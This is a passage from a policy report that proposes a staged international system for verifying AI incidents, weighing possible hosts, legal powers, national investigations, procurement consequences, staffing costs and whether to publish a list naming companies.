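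The body should publish its evaluation plan before it issues its first list, and the plan should state what result would count as failure. The body should also give outside researchers the data, with personal details removed, because it depends on governments for money and so has an interest in finding that its list works.

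## Choosing who runs the system and what powers it has

An AI reporting body could demand a company's records or protect a witness only if governments gave it those powers, so the choice of host depends largely on which governments would cooperate with it. The candidates are a UN office, the OECD, the network of national AI safety and security institutes, and a new organisation created by treaty. The network could probably start soonest, but a body with its own legal powers should take over before anyone publishes a company's name.

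### Four possible hosts

| Host | US and China | Technical skill | Access to evidence | Independence | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN office | Both are members | Low at first | None without national laws | Weak if the Secretary-General decides | At least two years |
| OECD | US only | Good on definitions; little experience of testing models | No access to company records | Moderate; members normally decide by consensus | Months for a common form; longer for investigations |
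| Network of institutes | US was a founder; China was not | High | Voluntary | Weak; governments run the institutes, which need companies' goodwill | Months for a pilot |
| Treaty body | Only if they ratify | It would have to recruit | Strong, if the treaty requires it | Potentially strong | Probably four years or more |

A UN office would have the widest membership, and the General Assembly could create it by majority vote, with no veto. Many countries have no other forum for discussing AI. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion on AI before.

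But the UN is slow. A 2024 UN report recommended the Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly set them up in August 2025, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. UN India reported the appointment of the panel's 40 experts in 2026. The Dialogue then met for two days and, as GDN Online noted, was not meant to produce a treaty. So the UN took about two years to create a forum and an expert panel, neither of which investigates incidents. A UN office would also be vulnerable to the pressure that has kept some armed forces off the UN's list of parties that commit grave violations against children.

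The OECD already has a reporting format and some experience naming companies. Governments that adhere to its guidelines for multinational companies must each run a national contact point, which hears complaints about companies, offers mediation and can publish a statement naming the company involved. The contact points belong to governments, though, and some are much more willing than others to criticise a company.

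The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, shows how a small group can grow to include rival powers. The G7 founded it in 1989 without a treaty, and both the United States and China now belong to it. The OECD houses its secretariat. The task force publicly lists countries with weak controls and agrees action plans with them. It lists governments rather than companies. The lists have influence partly because banks treat listed countries as risky.

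The institutes have the most relevant skills. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, began in 2024 with nine countries and the European Union. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of a closed discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, raises the main objection to using the network. Companies let the institutes test models before release because the relationship is not adversarial, and enforcement powers would undermine that relationship. Regulators have enforcement powers but lack the institutes' skills, and few formal channels connect the two groups. If the institutes ran a public list, they could therefore lose the access that makes them useful.

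A treaty could give investigators a legal right to evidence, but governments would need years to agree on one. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which created an international inspectorate, took over a decade to negotiate and then more than four years to enter into force after it opened for signature in January 1993. The treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. An AI treaty should take effect once a modest number of states have joined, whichever states they are.

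### What governments promised in late 2026

Four initiatives offered some of what a reporting body would need, but none provides for independently verifying an incident or naming the organisation responsible.

On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted it within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. In the formal call, as quoted by the UN's news service, he asks governments only to "begin discussions". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he told the Security Council the next day that countries needed common methods to verify risks and that accountability must extend to AI companies.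 The call is not binding, so no government has had to decide whether to stay out, and Guterres's successor would have to take it up.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories of the Paris Call of 9 November as nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. President Macron later put the total at 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

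Signatories promise to share information about serious incidents and to build rapid alert systems. They agree on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but do not commit to creating one. The independent evaluation they endorse covers models and safety standards, and developers need to support it only "where appropriate". The most useful promise for a reporting body may be the governments' offer of confidential channels for whistleblowers who report systemic risks.

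Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could reach more of the important countries, because Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and both the United States and China are members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims, including that developers report incidents quickly and that independent experts check how developers manage risks. Nobody has signed anything yet. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain has put this agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so the institute will probably depend on companies' consent for some time.

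The White House accord of 29 September is more specific, but it covers only six companies, all American: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed dates for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews have dates in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

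The audits matter internationally because Google and Meta joined the accord but not the Paris Call. Their auditors may be the only outsiders with regular access to evidence about their models. But each company will hire its own auditor, and the nonbinding accord gives investigators in Kenya or Brazil no right to see what the auditor finds.

### Powers that only states can give

**Power to demand records.** Each participating country would need a law that lets its regulator demand evidence on the international body's behalf and send it abroad. The law should cover deployers as well as developers. According to The Future Society's summary, contracts usually prevent companies in a supply chain from seeing one another's data, so none of them can trace a failure through the whole system. If a developer's home country refused to pass such a law, investigators could still collect records from the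 hospital or bank that used the product.

Companies and governments will not hand over sensitive files unless leaking them is a crime wherever the investigators work. The body would also need agreements with security agencies, since Gomez and Machado found that some state-run influence campaigns had left no signal in any developer's systems and that only intelligence services and journalists had detected them.

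Governments will insist on a right to withhold information for national security, and could easily abuse it. Guterres told the Security Council that the line between civilian and military technology is blurring, so a government might classify a failure in a product that both hospitals and the military use. A minister who withholds evidence should have to sign a statement saying so. The body could then label the case "unresolved" and publish the government's name.

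Investigators need immunity from lawsuits and arrest over their official work. The UN's immunity comes from a 1946 convention, and other organisations may have less. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a 1945 US law gives international organisations only the same limited immunity as foreign governments, which does not cover commercial activities. An informal network has no immunity of its own, which is a strong reason not to let it publish findings against companies. The body's head should be able to waive immunity if an investigator sells secrets or invents evidence.

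**Protecting people and companies that report.** The Future Society recommends voiding non-disclosure agreements when companies use them to stop staff from reporting AI hazards to "competent authorities". National laws would have to include the international body among those authorities. The laws should also cover reports of harm to individuals, which may not count as a "systemic risk" in the Paris Call's sense. Companies may fear that discussing faults with competitors would breach competition law, so The Future Society also proposes legal safe harbours for such exchanges.

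### National investigations with international checks

An international body could not investigate every incident itself, and national regulators would object if it tried. Countries could divide the work as they do in aviation. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline, the designer and the manufacturer can send representatives. For an AI incident, the regulator in the country where the harm occurred would lead, and the regulator in the developer's home country would obtain the company's records.

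This arrangement reduces the problem of a government judging its own company but does not remove it. The harm and the developer can be in the same country, as when an American chatbot injures an American patient or a Mistral AI model causes harm in a French hospital. When a public agency deploys the system, the government is judging itself. In all these cases, the national regulator should gather the evidence, and reviewers from other countries should decide on the label.

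The international body would check all deaths, all disputed cases and a random sample of the rest. The sample has to include reports that regulators rejected, because a government protecting a company would be more likely to dismiss a true report than to confirm a false one. Suppose a regulator receives 50 reports about its country's companies and wrongly rejects five. If the body rechecked five of the 50 at random, it would have a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of the errors. Rechecking 20 would raise the chance to 93 per cent. The body would therefore need to check a larger share of cases from regulators that have few.

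Some countries have no regulator able to investigate an AI system. The international body should investigate for them at first, because harm in those countries would otherwise go unrecorded. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley complained that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. Small states would have even less reason to support a system that left out their cases.

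### What could follow from a listing

The body could publish a list, but other organisations would have to impose any consequences.

| Consequence | Who would have to act | Could a single state block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public buyers suspend purchases | Each government or public hospital; the UN for its own purchases | Only for its own purchases, though it could challenge other countries' bans under trade agreements |
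| Regulators attach conditions to a licence | A national regulator with a law that allows it | Only on its own territory |
| Insurers raise premiums or refuse cover | Private insurers | Not easily, though it could offer public insurance instead |
| Companies tell investors about a listing | Securities regulators or stock exchanges | Yes, for a company whose shares trade only there |
| UN sanctions | The Security Council | Yes, if it is a permanent member |

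Procurement is probably the best place to start, since a health ministry can change its own buying rules without waiting for anyone else. Any suspension should cover only the function that failed, so a hospital might stop using a chatbot for dose advice but keep using it to write up notes. Buyers should respond to a listing by demanding evidence of repair, not with an automatic ban, because the body's standard of evidence would be lower than a court's.

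Macron and Mottley have each proposed going further. Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. Mottley wants buyers to have the right to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of sale. A contract could make a listing one of the events that trigger this right. The United States could not veto such a clause between Barbados and an American company, but the company could refuse to sell on those terms. Barbados, with 300,000 people, has little bargaining power. Several Caribbean governments buying together would have more.

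Insurance needs no government decision, but insurers could exclude AI harm from their policies altogether, which might make it harder for victims to get compensation. Disclosure to investors may not always need a new rule either, since stock exchange rules commonly require companies to reveal events that could affect their share price. Those rules would not help investors in private companies, which publish much less.

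### A staged design

Governments are unlikely to give a new body all these powers at once. Each stage in the table below produces something useful even if the next one never happens. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | Who runs it | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Common format and confidential exchange | Regulators and institutes share reports in the same form | The network, using the OECD's criteria | 15 countries contribute for a year; two readers classify at least 80 per cent of a sample the same way; no serious leak |
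| 2. Joint verification | Two teams from different countries separately investigate the same 20 incidents | The network, with regulators | The teams agree on the label in at least 16 cases; investigators obtain the essential records in at least 16 |
| 3. Public findings | The body publishes what happened and names those responsible | A new independent body | After two years, fewer than 5 per cent of findings have needed a major correction; companies have left more than a quarter of the published faults unrepaired for six months |
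| 4. List and corrective plans | A separate panel lists companies and agencies, and the body negotiates plans with them | The same body | A review after three years, with power to end the list |

Even the first stage would reveal patterns that no single company can see. If the same fault appears twice at each of five developers, each may dismiss it as chance, but someone who sees all ten cases will probably look for a common cause. Gomez and Machado point out that finding such patterns requires shared definitions, compatible data formats and agreements to exchange data. Countries could keep their own laws and convert their reports to the common format. The Future Society recommends this approach because countries differ in capacity and risk tolerance. India, which is outside the OECD, has announced a national AI incident database that could contribute.

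The second stage uses 20 cases because a smaller trial could mislead. Two teams with a true agreement rate of only 60 per cent would have about a 17 per cent chance of agreeing on at least eight of ten cases, but only about a 5 per cent chance of agreeing on at least 16 of 20. In at least five of the cases, one team should come from the developer's home country. If the home-country team is consistently more lenient, governments should not let home regulators decide the labels.

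The new body would take over at the third stage. A group of willing states could found it by treaty and leave it open to everyone else. The G7 likewise started the Financial Action Task Force with a few members. Work on the treaty should begin during the first stage because ratification is slow. The United States and China would not have to join at the start. Without the United States, the body would depend on American companies' voluntary cooperation, and those that signed the Paris Call would be the obvious ones to ask.

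The estimate below is for the fourth stage, when the body would have the most work. It assumes that national regulators investigate 1,000 incidents a year and the body checks a quarter of them.

| Task | Cases a year | Hours per case | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen incoming alerts | 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 |
| Check a national regulator's file | 200 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Repeat the investigation | 40 | 300 | 12,000 |
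| Investigate inside a company | 10 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| Confirm each finding (two reviewers, 20 hours each) | 250 | 40 | 10,000 |
| Monitor a corrective plan | 15 | 400 | 6,000 |
| **Total** | | | **51,000** |

If each employee spends 1,500 hours a year on cases, the body needs 34 people for this work. Adding 60 per cent for translators, lawyers, security staff and managers brings the total to about 54. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $11 million a year, not including computing and the listing panel. The estimate of hours for work inside a company is based on METR's study of Anthropic. The other hours are guesses that measurements from the second stage would replace.

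The estimate depends heavily on national regulators' investigations. If the body had to repeat them in all 200 cases where it would otherwise only check a file, it would need 54,000 more hours of work, bringing its total staff to about 112. A tenfold increase in alerts would have the same effect.

### Whether to stop before the list

Public findings might bring most of the benefits of a list. Once the third stage is working, a hospital can read that a chatbot recommended dangerous doses, an insurer can raise its price, and a court can order the company to produce the evidence. A list would add a label and a formal process for removing it. The evidence that such labels change behaviour is mixed even for armies, and models change so quickly that a company could spend a year on the list for a product it no longer sells.

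A list could also make the findings worse. Participants in The Future Society's discussion warned that fear of punishment discourages disclosure. Companies that cooperate also have more of their failures verified, so an international list might mostly name cooperative companies from countries that had joined. Buyers could then switch to competitors that look safer only because nobody can inspect them. Listed companies would have good reason to leave, and their governments might follow, which would also end the exchange of reports and the joint investigations. On this view, governments should promise from the start never to create a list, because companies will share less early on if they expect one later.

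This argument is serious, and it would be decisive if companies repaired their faults after public findings. Some might not, especially if a fault is profitable and most users never read the findings. A finding describes a past event, and the public cannot tell whether the danger has ended unless someone has agreed a test and a deadline with the company. Without a list, the body could still ask for a corrective plan, but a company that ignored the request would lose little.

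The test for leaving the third stage is meant to provide evidence for deciding whether to create a list. If companies repair at least three-quarters of the published faults within six months, the body should not create one. If they repair fewer, it should try a list for a single type of harm and watch whether companies start to withhold records. Governments should announce this rule before the first stage begins, so that companies know they can avoid a list by repairing faults.
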